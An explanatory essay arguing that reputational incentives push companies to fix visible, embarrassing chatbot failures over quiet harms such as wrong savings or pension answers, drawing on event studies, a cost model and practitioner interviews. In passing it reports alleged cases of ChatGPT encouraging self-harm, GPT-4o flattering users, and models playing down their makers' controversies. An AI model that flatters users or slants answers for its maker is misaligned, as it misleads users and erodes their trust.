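# How reputational incentives shape which AI failures companies choose to measure and fix

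## Embarrassing outputs, quiet harms and the companies that test for them

AI companies cannot look for every way their chatbots might fail or fix every failure they find. Their choices depend partly on law, cost, ease of measurement and reputation. The reputational incentive is the part of a company's motive to prevent a failure that comes from the customers, investors, staff or public trust it expects to lose. Some failures put a lot of public trust at risk but do users almost no harm, while others cost users money and never become public.

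In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, asked the chatbot of DPD, a European parcel delivery company, about a missing parcel. By his account in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears And Calls Company 'Worst Delivery Firm'*, the chatbot could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a person or give him the call center's number. He began to play with it, asking first for a joke, as Fortune (2024) reported, and then for better delivery firms and over-the-top hatred of DPD. The chatbot swore, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. One of his posts about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat.

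When TechInformed covered the incident, Beauchamp's post had more than 25,000 likes, but he still didn't have his parcel and knew only that it had been sent back. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), a partly machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, counts the episode as an incident because it harmed DPD's reputation. The entry's summary mentions the parcel only to explain why Beauchamp was using the chatbot.

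Suppose a woman keeps £20,000 in an instant-access savings account that pays 1.5 percent. She asks her bank's chatbot whether the bank has a better rate with the same access. The chatbot thanks her for the question, correctly explains what instant access means, and tells her that she already has the best rate. But the bank opened an instant-access account paying 4 percent two months earlier. If she stays put, she loses £500 a year. A thousand customers with the same balance and the same answer would lose £500,000 a year between them, but a screenshot of the chat would show nothing unusual enough to post.

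*AI Financial Advice* (2026), which combined survey responses with simulations, found that AI advice on saving broadly matches what economists recommend for spreading income over a lifetime. The advice departed from those recommendations in subtle ways, such as letting a portfolio drift with the market.

### Two categories and four properties

An embarrassing output is an AI response that is easy to share and that an ordinary observer recognizes at once as offensive, absurd or scandalous. A quiet harm is a loss caused by an AI response that looks acceptable, so the user may never notice the loss or trace it to the AI. A single failure can be both, because the first term describes a response and the second describes its effect on someone. Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these failures. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarizes a workshop whose participants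 asked for clearer taxonomies of chatbot harm and for a distinction between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that produce them.

The DPD chatbot's failure differs from the savings answer in whether the user can recognize it, whether people can share it, whether anyone can trace it to the firm, and how much the user loses. Beauchamp needed no expertise to see that something had gone wrong. His screenshots made sense to strangers and had DPD's name on them. He lost nothing from the swearing itself. The saver loses interest she could have earned, but she would have to know the bank's other rates to notice.

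There is some direct evidence that people can fail to recognize poor financial advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) gave each participant the profile of an imaginary investor, had them discuss four stocks with a chatbot, and asked them to rank the stocks. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the profile. In one part of the study, 29 people tried both a chatbot with notes on the investor's preferences and one without. The average correlation between their rankings and the expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.31 with the notes and 0.11 without. Yet participants trusted the two chatbots about equally, and their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven questions, which asked whether the advisor supplied the financial knowledge they needed.

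In the other part, 31 people compared a chatbot that had an extroverted manner with one that had a conscientious manner. They were more willing to use the extroverted one, but their rankings after talking to it agreed less with the expert's (0.12 versus 0.26).

The study was small and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now old. Participants had none of their own money at stake, and a sample of 29 can easily miss a real difference in ratings. But the result has a plausible explanation. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models base investment advice mostly on the client's stated appetite for risk and largely ignore age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. A client who calls herself cautious therefore gets cautious advice, which sounds right to her because it matches what she said.

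### Where the categories overlap

When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the failure can be both a quiet harm and an embarrassing output. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. If the allegations are true, these failures began as quiet harms and later became embarrassing outputs. A person in distress may mistake such a conversation for support, but once a relative or lawyer publishes the log, any reader can see what is wrong with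 it.

Another suit is closer to the savings answer. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. A tapering schedule looks like ordinary medical information, and most people could not tell a safe one from a dangerous one, even in a newspaper. People went back to the chat because she had died.

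| Failure | Can the user recognize it? | Can people share it? | Can anyone trace it to the firm? | What does the user lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPD's chatbot swears and insults DPD | At once | Yes, in one screenshot | Yes | Nothing, beyond time |
| Savings answer (invented) | Probably never | Not to any effect | Only by checking the chat against the bank's rates | £500 a year |
| Encouragement of self-harm (alleged) | Perhaps not during the chat | Yes, once someone publishes the log | Yes, if the log survives | Possibly their life |
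| Schedule for stopping epilepsy medicine (alleged) | Not without medical knowledge | Only together with the outcome | Yes, if the log survives | Possibly their life |

A serious enough loss can make a failure public even when the wording of the response would not have drawn attention. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October 2026 and five more from private plaintiffs. Someone who loses £500 in interest is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Modest harms spread over many people are the most likely to stay out of public view, even though they can add up to a large sum.

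### Who makes the choices, and with what tools

A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains an AI model and sets its default behavior. A deployer, such as DPD or the bank in the savings example, offers a product or service built on a model, whoever trained it. The deployer decides what the chatbot is for, which documents it can draw on, which filters to switch on and what to test before launch. Vendors sell deployers software for testing and filtering, and a deployer that buys its tests from a vendor also adopts some of the vendor's ideas about what is worth testing.

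One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models and sells filters for them. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, a vendor of testing tools. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use those tools.

An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model or product on a defined behavior. It needs a set of prompts, a way to run them and a rule for scoring the replies. DPD could send the same hundred provocations to every new version of its chatbot and count the replies that contain abuse. A person or another AI model can judge this from the reply alone. But to score the savings answer, the tester needs the bank's current rates and the customer's circumstances, and has to update the answer key whenever a rate changes.

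Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by an international group of experts, defines it as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Beauchamp did an amateur version of this. Red teaming finds failures that nobody had thought to list, and an evaluation can then count how often they recur. But red teamers have to recognize a failure when they see it, so one who does not know the bank's rates will miss the error in the savings answer.

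A guardrail is a filter, rule or instruction that blocks or changes an AI system's inputs or outputs while it is in use. Google Cloud's safety guide for Gemini describes several. Gemini's content filters rate a response for categories such as sexual content, hate, harassment and danger, and block it if the rating passes a threshold set by the deployer. System instructions are standing orders to the model, such as to avoid politics or keep to the brand's tone. A deployer can also pay for a second model call to check whether the first answer is acceptable.

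The guide lists offensive content, "brand safety" and inaccuracy as separate risks. Brand safety there covers a tone that does not suit the company, praise for competitors and anything else that could damage its reputation. DPD's chatbot did most of this in one conversation. The savings answer would count only as inaccurate, and the guide describes only one individual tool, a check by a second model, as protecting against hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact. This supports only limited conclusions, because the guide covers one company's products and a filter can catch a swear word without any knowledge of the world but cannot catch a wrong interest rate that way.

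Guardrails can also cause embarrassment. Virgin Money, a British bank, apologized to a customer after its chatbot scolded them for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The chatbot had apparently mistaken the bank's own name for an insult. If a language filter was responsible, the bank had installed it to prevent this kind of news story.

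### Where "brand safety" came from

The phrase "brand safety" comes from advertising, where it means keeping a company's ads away from content that could damage the brand. The issue became urgent in March 2017, when news reports showed ads running beside extremist videos on YouTube and more than 250 advertisers joined a boycott, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. YouTube responded with automatic checks on videos eligible for advertising and settings that let advertisers choose how much risk to accept (Griffin, 2023, *From brand safety to suitability*). Other large platforms later offered similar settings.

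*Brands in Unsafe Places*, which used Twitter data and six experiments, supports the advertisers' worry. It found that consumers trust a brand less when its ad appears beside offensive or harmful material. But the industry's rules sort content by topic. The standard list of unsafe categories, the "Dirty Dozen", includes tobacco, so a strict reading would keep ads away from a scientist's post about the dangers of smoking. Griffin found that YouTube withheld ads from videos discussing terrorism, war or death, which gives professional video makers a reason to avoid subjects the public may need to know about.

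Advertisers have also pushed platforms toward changes that many users wanted. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, large companies, encouraged by civil rights groups, announced a boycott of Facebook ads over hate speech. The major platforms soon agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the advertisers'. Griffin doubts, however, that the interests of big advertisers and racial justice movements will usually coincide.

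In advertising, brand safety concerns offensive material that belongs to somebody else and that the brand has little control over. A company's chatbot, however, speaks for the company. Google's guide still keeps accuracy separate from brand safety, though one might expect brand safety for chatbots to include it, since a bank that misinforms its customers has a problem with its own product.

### When protecting the brand also protects users

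Work done to protect a brand also serves users if the failures that companies test for and fix are the ones that harm users most. One way to check is to rank failures by total harm (the number of people affected times the average harm) and compare that ranking with the order in which companies test for and fix them. A chatbot that encourages suicide should be near the top of both lists. The DPD chatbot's swearing ranks near the bottom for harm, yet DPD dealt with it at once. The savings answer could rank high for harm and be missing from the companies' list.

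Some failures may help a company's brand. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether popular AI models discuss their own makers' controversies as frankly as those of other companies, and found that some play down their makers' controversies. An ordinary user would not notice, because the pattern appears only when many responses are compared statistically. The paper leaves open whether the companies intended it. Either way, a developer that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to fix it.

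The timing of a repair is better evidence of a company's motive than the order in which it tests for and repairs faults. If a company has known about a fault for months and repairs it the day after a post goes viral, reputation is the most likely explanation. The order alone doesn't reveal the motive. A bank may test for abuse before it tests for wrong rates because abuse is easier to score, and it may test its rates because a regulator requires it.

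## Why a visible failure can cost a company more than a harmful one

A company that spends its testing budget to protect its profits will start with the failures that cost it the most money. Those may not be the failures that harm users most, and a simple model shows how much the two groups can differ.

Take one type of failure that happens n times a year. Each failure has a chance v of becoming public, and a public failure costs the firm r in lost business. Each also has a chance c of leading to a successful legal claim, which costs the firm L. The firm's expected yearly cost from this type of failure is

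B = n(v·r + c·L)

If the average user affected loses h, users together lose

H = n·h

Suppose that each year a bank's chatbot swears at 100 customers and gives 200,000 a wrong answer about savings. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Swearing | Wrong savings answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year (n) | 100 | 200,000 |
| Chance that a failure becomes public (v) | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
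| Business lost per public failure (r) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a successful claim (c) | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a claim to the bank (L) | None | $1,000 |
| Average loss to the user (h) | $1 | $150 |
| **Yearly cost to the bank (B)** | **$2 million** | **$220,000** |
| **Yearly cost to users (H)** | **$100** | **$30 million** |

Two of the hundred swearing outbursts become public each year, and each of those costs the bank $1 million. A wrong savings answer makes the news about once in five years, at an average cost of $200,000 a year, and twenty successful claims add $20,000. The wrong answers therefore cost the bank less than 1 percent of what they cost customers. If stopping either failure cost $500,000 a year, the bank would make money by stopping the outbursts but lose money by correcting the savings answers, even though the correction would save its customers $30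 million.

The result depends heavily on v. If a wrong savings answer had about a one in 100,000 chance of becoming public, roughly ten times the chance in the table, the bank's two costs would be equal at $2 million. For legal claims to have the same effect, about nine customers in a thousand would have to win $1,000 each, ninety times as many as in the table. The bank would still be paying only $2 million for $30 million of harm.

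A company can also lower its costs by making failures less visible. Halving v saves the bank as much lost business as halving n, but it doesn't help customers. A chatbot that stays courteous and vague when it doesn't know a rate is less likely to end up in a screenshot than one that invents an absurd rate, whether or not the customer is better informed.

The model leaves out a good deal. The tenth story about a swearing chatbot probably costs less than the first, and a severe enough harm raises its own chance of publicity, as the lawsuits over deaths show. The table also gives both kinds of story the same r, which may be its most doubtful figure. A report that a bank had misinformed 200,000 savers could drive away far more customers than a rude poem. If such a report cost the bank $10 million instead of $1 million, the wrong savings answers would cost it about $2 million a year, the same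 as the swearing. Estimating the cost of a quiet harm therefore requires finding out both whether anyone discovers it and how customers and investors react if someone does.

### When buyers cannot judge what they bought

Customers can judge some products before buying them and others after using them. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. The usual example is a repair, since a driver whose car runs well afterward still can't tell whether the garage replaced a part unnecessarily.

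Financial advice from a chatbot is often a credence good, meaning that customers cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. A saver who stays in the wrong account still receives interest, and her statement does not show the interest she missed. If customers cannot tell good advice from bad, as in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, they cannot switch to the bank that gives better advice, so a bank gains few customers by improving its advice.

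The same chatbot can be an ordinary product in other respects. Any customer can tell whether it is polite, quick and fluent, so a bank that improves these things can expect a return. Credence goods also vary in how hard they are to check. Our saver could look up the bank's rates in ten minutes, but she has no reason to after the chatbot has told her she already has the best one.

A related problem arises inside the company when an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out. The employer may then do better with a weaker bonus or a fixed wage.

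A chatbot team is in a similar position if its manager sees a weekly count of abusive replies but no count of wrong savings rates. An afternoon of work on the abuse filter improves a number the manager will look at, while an afternoon of checking answers about savings rates does not, and may even make the team look worse by turning up errors nobody knew about. The theory applies only where the tasks compete. A better underlying model might both swear less and read the rate table more accurately, so the team would not have to choose.

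*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how measured scores affect an industry. The simulation contains six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, several kinds of funder, a regulator, the media and an organization that publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Each developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark and each consumer group weights these areas differently. In the main runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator and decide how to divide their budgets, while consumers follow fixed rules.

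Developers cannot see a benchmark's exact weights or how satisfied consumers are, but they learn about the weights by comparing the scores they expected with the scores they got. Across the 13 benchmarks, reasoning and coding get more weight than consumers need, while communication gets too little early in a run and safety too little late in it. Developers who follow the scores therefore build a different mix of abilities from the one their customers want, without anyone intending to game the tests.

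One remedy is to keep the test questions and their weighting secret. When Dave and colleagues switched from public to private tests, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks but widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mainly rewards knowledge, but its gap widened because the private version shifts some of the credit to reasoning, a skill developers have built up for the other benchmarks. Scores therefore rise without any gain in medical knowledge. Similarly, a bank that bought a model for its high score on a specialist test could get one that reasons well but lacks the specialist facts.

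Incidents take effect much faster than scores in the simulation. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident in a single round, which represents a month. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, and the developer had only partly recovered by the end of the run. The researchers wrote the rule that bad press makes users look for alternatives, so this run illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real markets behave this way. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Real markets are probably worse in one respect, because the simulated consumers' satisfaction reflects what a model can actually do for them, while a real saver can be perfectly satisfied with an answer that costs her £500 a year.

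### What bad news costs in other industries

Researchers have tried for decades to measure reputational loss, mostly with event studies. An event study compares a company's share price around bad news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference is the abnormal return. To isolate reputation, researchers subtract what the company must pay in fines, compensation or cleanup. They treat the rest as investors' estimate of the business the company will lose because people trust it less. This estimate corresponds to r in the model.

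Most such studies have trouble with timing, because news of an investigation, a charge and a penalty comes out over months or years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a setting that largely avoids this problem. Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only once, after they had concluded it and set the penalty. Private lawsuits by shareholders were also practically unknown in Britain. The researchers began with 341 cases, kept the 83 that involved listed companies, and then removed those with leaks, unspecified compensation, changes of ownership or other company news at the same time, which left 40.

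In the three days around the announcement, these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68 percent relative to the market. The average conceals a sharp split:

| Who suffered from the misconduct | Cases | Abnormal change in share value | Fine and compensation, as share of firm value | Estimated effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
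| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) | 0.19% | +0.43% (not significant) |

The third-party cases included failures to guard against money laundering and to report transactions. Their average fine was slightly higher than in the customer and investor cases, so bigger fines do not explain the split. Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss across all 40 cases at nearly nine times the fines. Going by their averages, the loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

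The ten cases in which firms sold customers unsuitable financial products are the most useful for comparison with chatbots. In December 2002 the regulator fined Abbey Life, an insurer owned by Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies, and the company's compensation bill came to £140 million. An endowment policy is a long-term investment meant to pay off a mortgage. A borrower with an unsuitable policy can make payments for years without noticing anything wrong, so this mis-selling is a good example of quiet harm before AI.

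This evidence counts against the claim that only embarrassment hurts a company. The firms' reputations suffered because they had harmed customers, in cases that involved no offensive language. But the regulator had already investigated, established the misconduct and published its finding, so v was 1 in the model. The study therefore suggests that r can be large for a harm that would not draw attention on its own, perhaps larger than for a rude chatbot, and that a company avoids the reputational loss mainly when no one exposes the harm.

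The estimate has weaknesses. The group of 26 mixes customers with investors, and six of the cases concerned companies that were late in giving information to the market. Shareholders have their own reasons to mark down a company that keeps information from them. Armour and colleagues checked whether cases of mis-selling and misleading advertising differed from the others in the group and found no significant difference, but with only 26 cases they could easily have missed one. When they restored most of the cases they had removed, the average fall for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32 percent.

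Pollution is a useful contrast because its victims usually have no dealings with the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies' shares fell when news of a violation came out, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment manager, the sample covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent over two days when the press first reported an allegation.

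The researchers could also find the penalties for 148 of the events. Fines, damages and cleanup averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, while share value fell by an average of only 0.62 percent. On average, then, the penalties more than account for the fall, without any separate loss of reputation. When cases that first came to light at settlement are excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) confirmed the finding with the original data in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

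Together, the studies suggest that a company loses trust when it harms people who do business with it, but that most of the penalty for harming anyone else has to come from the law. Fraud fits this pattern because its victims are people the firm trades with, and Mirova reports earlier work which found that lost reputation makes up more than 90 percent of the penalty for fraud.

A bank's saver is clearly a customer, but other people affected by chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot may invent a criminal record for someone who has never used it. Someone waiting for a parcel usually didn't choose the courier; the shop did. Evidence from pollution and finance suggests that a company would lose little business by harming such people, however seriously. DPD's experience suggests an exception when a bystander shares a funny screenshot that reaches the people who do choose the company.

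### How investors and consumers react to AI failures

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value, as in the studies of other industries, and the effects were larger at small firms and in recent years. But an event study can only include failures that the public heard about, so it can help estimate r but not how many failures stayed hidden.

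*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04 percent, at five American banks and financial firms. That is about eight times the fall that Armour and colleagues found when a regulator announced that a firm had harmed its customers or investors. With only five firms, one collapse in a share price could produce most of the average, so the figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary chatbot error would cost a bank.

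In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked at what investors fear before anything goes wrong. They studied American companies outside the technology sector around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. To estimate how well each company would handle AI's social risks, they used ESG scores, which rate how companies manage environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies underperformed those in the best-rated fifth by about 4 percentage points. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and the privacy and data security part of the score mattered most.

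Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for the two groups, but insurance against a very large fall in the share price became more expensive for companies with poor social ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had become more worried about rare disasters. Their model treats AI harm as a sudden jump: in most years nothing happens, and occasionally the company suffers a data breach, a discrimination suit or a scandal. This describes an embarrassing output rather well, but not 200,000 wrong savings answers, which take a little money from customers every day and may never cause a sudden fall in the share price.

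Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, reached a different result on privacy. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk, published from 2016 to 2025, by type of harm and tested whether shares sensitive to each type of news earned higher returns, as they should if investors demand payment for bearing the risk. This was true only for news about misinformation, and not for news about privacy and security. Shares that rose most with misinformation news earned about half a percent a month more than shares that rose least, after adjusting for other known risks.

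The word "misinformation" could mislead here, because the peaks in that news series came from events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets the result as a reaction to how clear AI policy was, which has little to do with errors such as a bank's wrong interest rates. The study did not test two categories closer to this subject, toxic content and unreliable systems, because none of the recurring news topics matched them. A single company's scandal would also be unlikely to show up in such a study, since investors can spread that risk by owning many companies. The company's own managers, who decide what to test, can't spread it.

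Banks also report losses to their supervisors, whether or not the press hears of them. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, used these records to compare large American banking groups and found that those investing more in AI had higher operational losses relative to their assets. External fraud, problems with clients and system failures accounted for the difference. So at least some problems with clients cost the bank money, with or without a scandal. But the records cover all of a bank's operations, not just its use of AI, and banks that invest heavily in AI may differ from the others in many ways.

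Evidence on consumers is thinner. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In real conversations, a small but not negligible share of users showed signs of a mental health crisis. When the researchers tested several commercial products, the chatbots often failed to recognize distress or respond suitably. In an experiment, consumers reacted badly to both risky and merely unhelpful replies, a reaction the researchers describe as a reputational risk for the companies.

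People's dislike of unhelpful replies shows that a reply can reduce goodwill toward a company without being scandalous. But a reply that ignores a cry for help looks wrong to most readers. An experiment closer to the savings example would show people a fluent, incorrect answer, measure how much they liked the company, then tell them about the error and measure again. The first measurement would capture the reaction the company normally faces, and the second the reaction it would face after an exposé.

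### Explanations other than reputation

A company may fix swearing before wrong advice without considering its reputation. For example, swearing is easier to score than advice, so a company that wanted the most fixes for its money might start there.

The cost of testing explains companies' choices better for some errors than for others. Advice about whether a client should hold more shares is hard to score, but a short program could check whether the chatbot quoted the right interest rate by comparing its answer with the bank's own database. Cost explains banks' choices well if they run this cheap, dull check as well as testing for abuse, but not if they test for abuse and skip it. The falling cost of testing offers another way to compare the cost and reputational explanations, because AI models can now grade many answers that once needed a human expert. If cost drives companies' choices,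 they should add tests of advice as grading becomes cheaper, whereas if reputation does, they should add them after a competitor's bad advice makes the news.

Law may also explain which failures companies choose to fix. Some content, especially sexual images of children, is illegal almost everywhere, and a company would have to block it even if no customer ever found out. But law doesn't obviously give companies more reason to fix embarrassing failures than harmful ones. It is generally legal for a chatbot to swear at a customer, while British regulators fined companies for mis-selling and misleading advertisements long before chatbots gave advice. If a company ran the same chatbot in two countries with similar press and customers, but only one country penalized wrong advice, a difference in testing between the two would suggest that law influences what the company tests.

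Repeat business works against the model's conclusion, because it can punish an unreliable product without any publicity. A programmer whose AI assistant writes faulty code finds out when the program crashes, and may cancel the subscription and tell nobody. The equation for B has no place for this customer. One can add q, the chance that a user notices a failure privately and leaves, and m, the profit the company then loses:

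B = n(v·r + c·L + q·m)

Suppose that one in twenty of the misinformed savers eventually notices and moves to another bank, and that each was worth $200 a year in profit. This adds $2 million a year to the cost of the wrong answers, making it slightly higher than the cost of the swearing, even without any press coverage. The argument for a bias toward embarrassing failures therefore depends on q being small, which is plausible for savings advice but much less so for code. Companies that sell both kinds of product offer a natural comparison. If repeat business drives testing, they should test hard where users can see errors for themselves and neglect the areas where users can't, even when neither has ever drawn press coverage.

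Comparing companies will rarely isolate the effect of reputation, because a failure that is easy to photograph is usually also easy to detect. To separate the two, researchers could run an experiment in which they give product managers descriptions of chatbot faults and randomly vary how many users each fault harms, how hard it is to detect, whether it breaks a law and whether a journalist has asked about it. The managers would then choose which faults to fix on a limited budget. If they gave a fault higher priority when a journalist had asked about it, with everything else equal, reputation would be the reason. Managers might give reputation less weight in an experiment than at work, so the result would probably understate the effect.

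## How a company learns that its AI has failed

A product manager can rank only the faults she knows about. She may learn of them from reporters, customers, user ratings, software that scans conversations, the company's own testers or outside researchers. Each source is better at revealing some kinds of failure than others.

Suppose a man of 40 earns £40,000 a year and pays 5 percent of it into his workplace pension, and his employer matches his contribution. He asks the pension company's chatbot whether his employer would pay more if he did. The chatbot relies on an old copy of the scheme booklet and replies that 5 percent is the most the employer will match, but the employer raised the limit to 8 percent last year. The man thanks the chatbot and leaves his contribution unchanged. He misses out on £1,200 a year from his employer, or £30,000 by the time he is 65, before any investment growth.

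### Press, complaints and ratings

The press and social media alert companies to failures that strangers can recognize, such as the DPD chatbot's swearing. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked how teams found out that their AI products treated some groups of people worse than others. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. The interviewed teams' products included web search, image captioning and early chatbots. Interviewees often said their teams learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or bad press. A software engineer working on image classification said a team has to release its model and will then know "if someone raises hell online".

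These interviews may overstate the role of press coverage, because the researchers looked for news stories about biased products and contacted the teams behind them. But the survey, which reached a wider group, had similar results. 51 percent of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80 percent suspected that there were some.

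Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams looked for weaknesses in advance. So these companies knew how to search for faults that nobody had complained about, but mostly did not search for unfairness this way. More than a third of survey respondents said their team did not prioritize fairness at all. Seven years later, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries, still called for agreed definitions of fairness, matching metrics and formal processes.

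Complaints can reveal failures that the press wouldn't find interesting, but a customer has to notice the error, and the company has to know the right answer. One developer told Holstein and colleagues about an image captioning system that recognized celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. Many customers complained, but nobody on the team knew what all the missing stars looked like, so it was hard to pick new training pictures. A single complaint is also easy to dismiss as a one-off. The manager of a translation product said that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept that it was real.

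The man with the pension doesn't know he has anything to complain about. At 65 he may find he has saved less than he hoped, but market returns, charges and his own pay will also have affected the total. To suspect the chatbot, he would have to remember a short conversation from 25 years earlier.

A user may give a wrong answer a thumbs-up. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews from early 2025 with 19 people whose teams build products on language models, in fields such as law, healthcare and education. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, but six questioned the value of simple ratings. One, who worked on legal document analysis, said a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several mistakes the product has made. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, but this doesn't help when a user is satisfied with a wrong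 answer.

Users and specialists can also disagree about what counts as a failure. An interviewee who worked on voice assistants for cars described tests in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted, because the assistant had done what the user wanted. Although the user was arguably the better judge in that case, specialists are better judges of the pension answer. A company that trained its chatbot to earn more thumbs-up would therefore reinforce the mistake, much as user ratings helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter people in 2025.

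### Scans and in-house tests

Software can scan every conversation, including the many that no one reports. It often uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as abuse, sexual content or talk of suicide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists classifiers in its *Voluntary commitments* as one detection method for monitoring after release. Such a scan can catch a serious failure on the day it happens. But somebody has to choose the categories, and a classifier that looks for ones like these won't flag a wrong figure in a polite exchange about pension contributions.

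A second AI model can judge the answers instead. Three of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed did this. One checked groundedness, the degree to which the documents supplied to the chatbot support its answer. Her colleagues had disagreed about what to measure and thought relevance was too hard. They settled on groundedness because the product managers understood it best and it was the option they "were rejecting the least".

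The pension answer would get a perfect groundedness score because 5 percent is the figure in the old booklet. The judging model would need the current rules to find the error, and a company that had thought to supply them would probably have given them to the chatbot too.

Human testers can also miss what they don't think to look for. One practitioner in the 2018 interviews described how everyone on the team collected "all the things that they can think of that could be offensive" and tested for them. A team that works this way will find plenty of embarrassing outputs but will miss an inoffensive error such as a wrong matching limit.

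Some teams, however, look for quiet errors. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees in the 2025 study worked with experts in their product's subject. Lawyers checked whether answers about the law were right, and interior designers scored the accuracy of a retailer's product. A software engineer on a system that turns clinical conversations into reports worried that one wrong word could negate the whole report. Such checks count against the idea that companies test only for what might embarrass them. But lawyers and doctors, unlike most pension savers, can often spot an error themselves and cancel the product, so companies may be checking partly to keep them as customers.

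A pensions expert testing the AI would know to ask about matching limits. But if the company runs schemes for thousands of employers, she would also have to ask about this particular employer and check the answer against a source newer than the booklet. Few teams have time for this. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that manual testing took up about three quarters of teams' effort and that only 36 percent of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products.

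### What reward programs pay for

Many technology companies run "bug bounty" programs, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. The rules of these programs are public, so they show which faults a company will pay to hear about. The programs of all three developers compared here concentrate on security.

| Developer | What its main program for AI faults rewards | Wrong facts or bad advice | Rude language |
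|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix | Excluded |
| Google | Attacks that change a user's account, leak data or steal a model | Excluded | Excluded, as a content issue |
| Anthropic | Weaknesses in its infrastructure and code | Excluded | Excluded, as model content |

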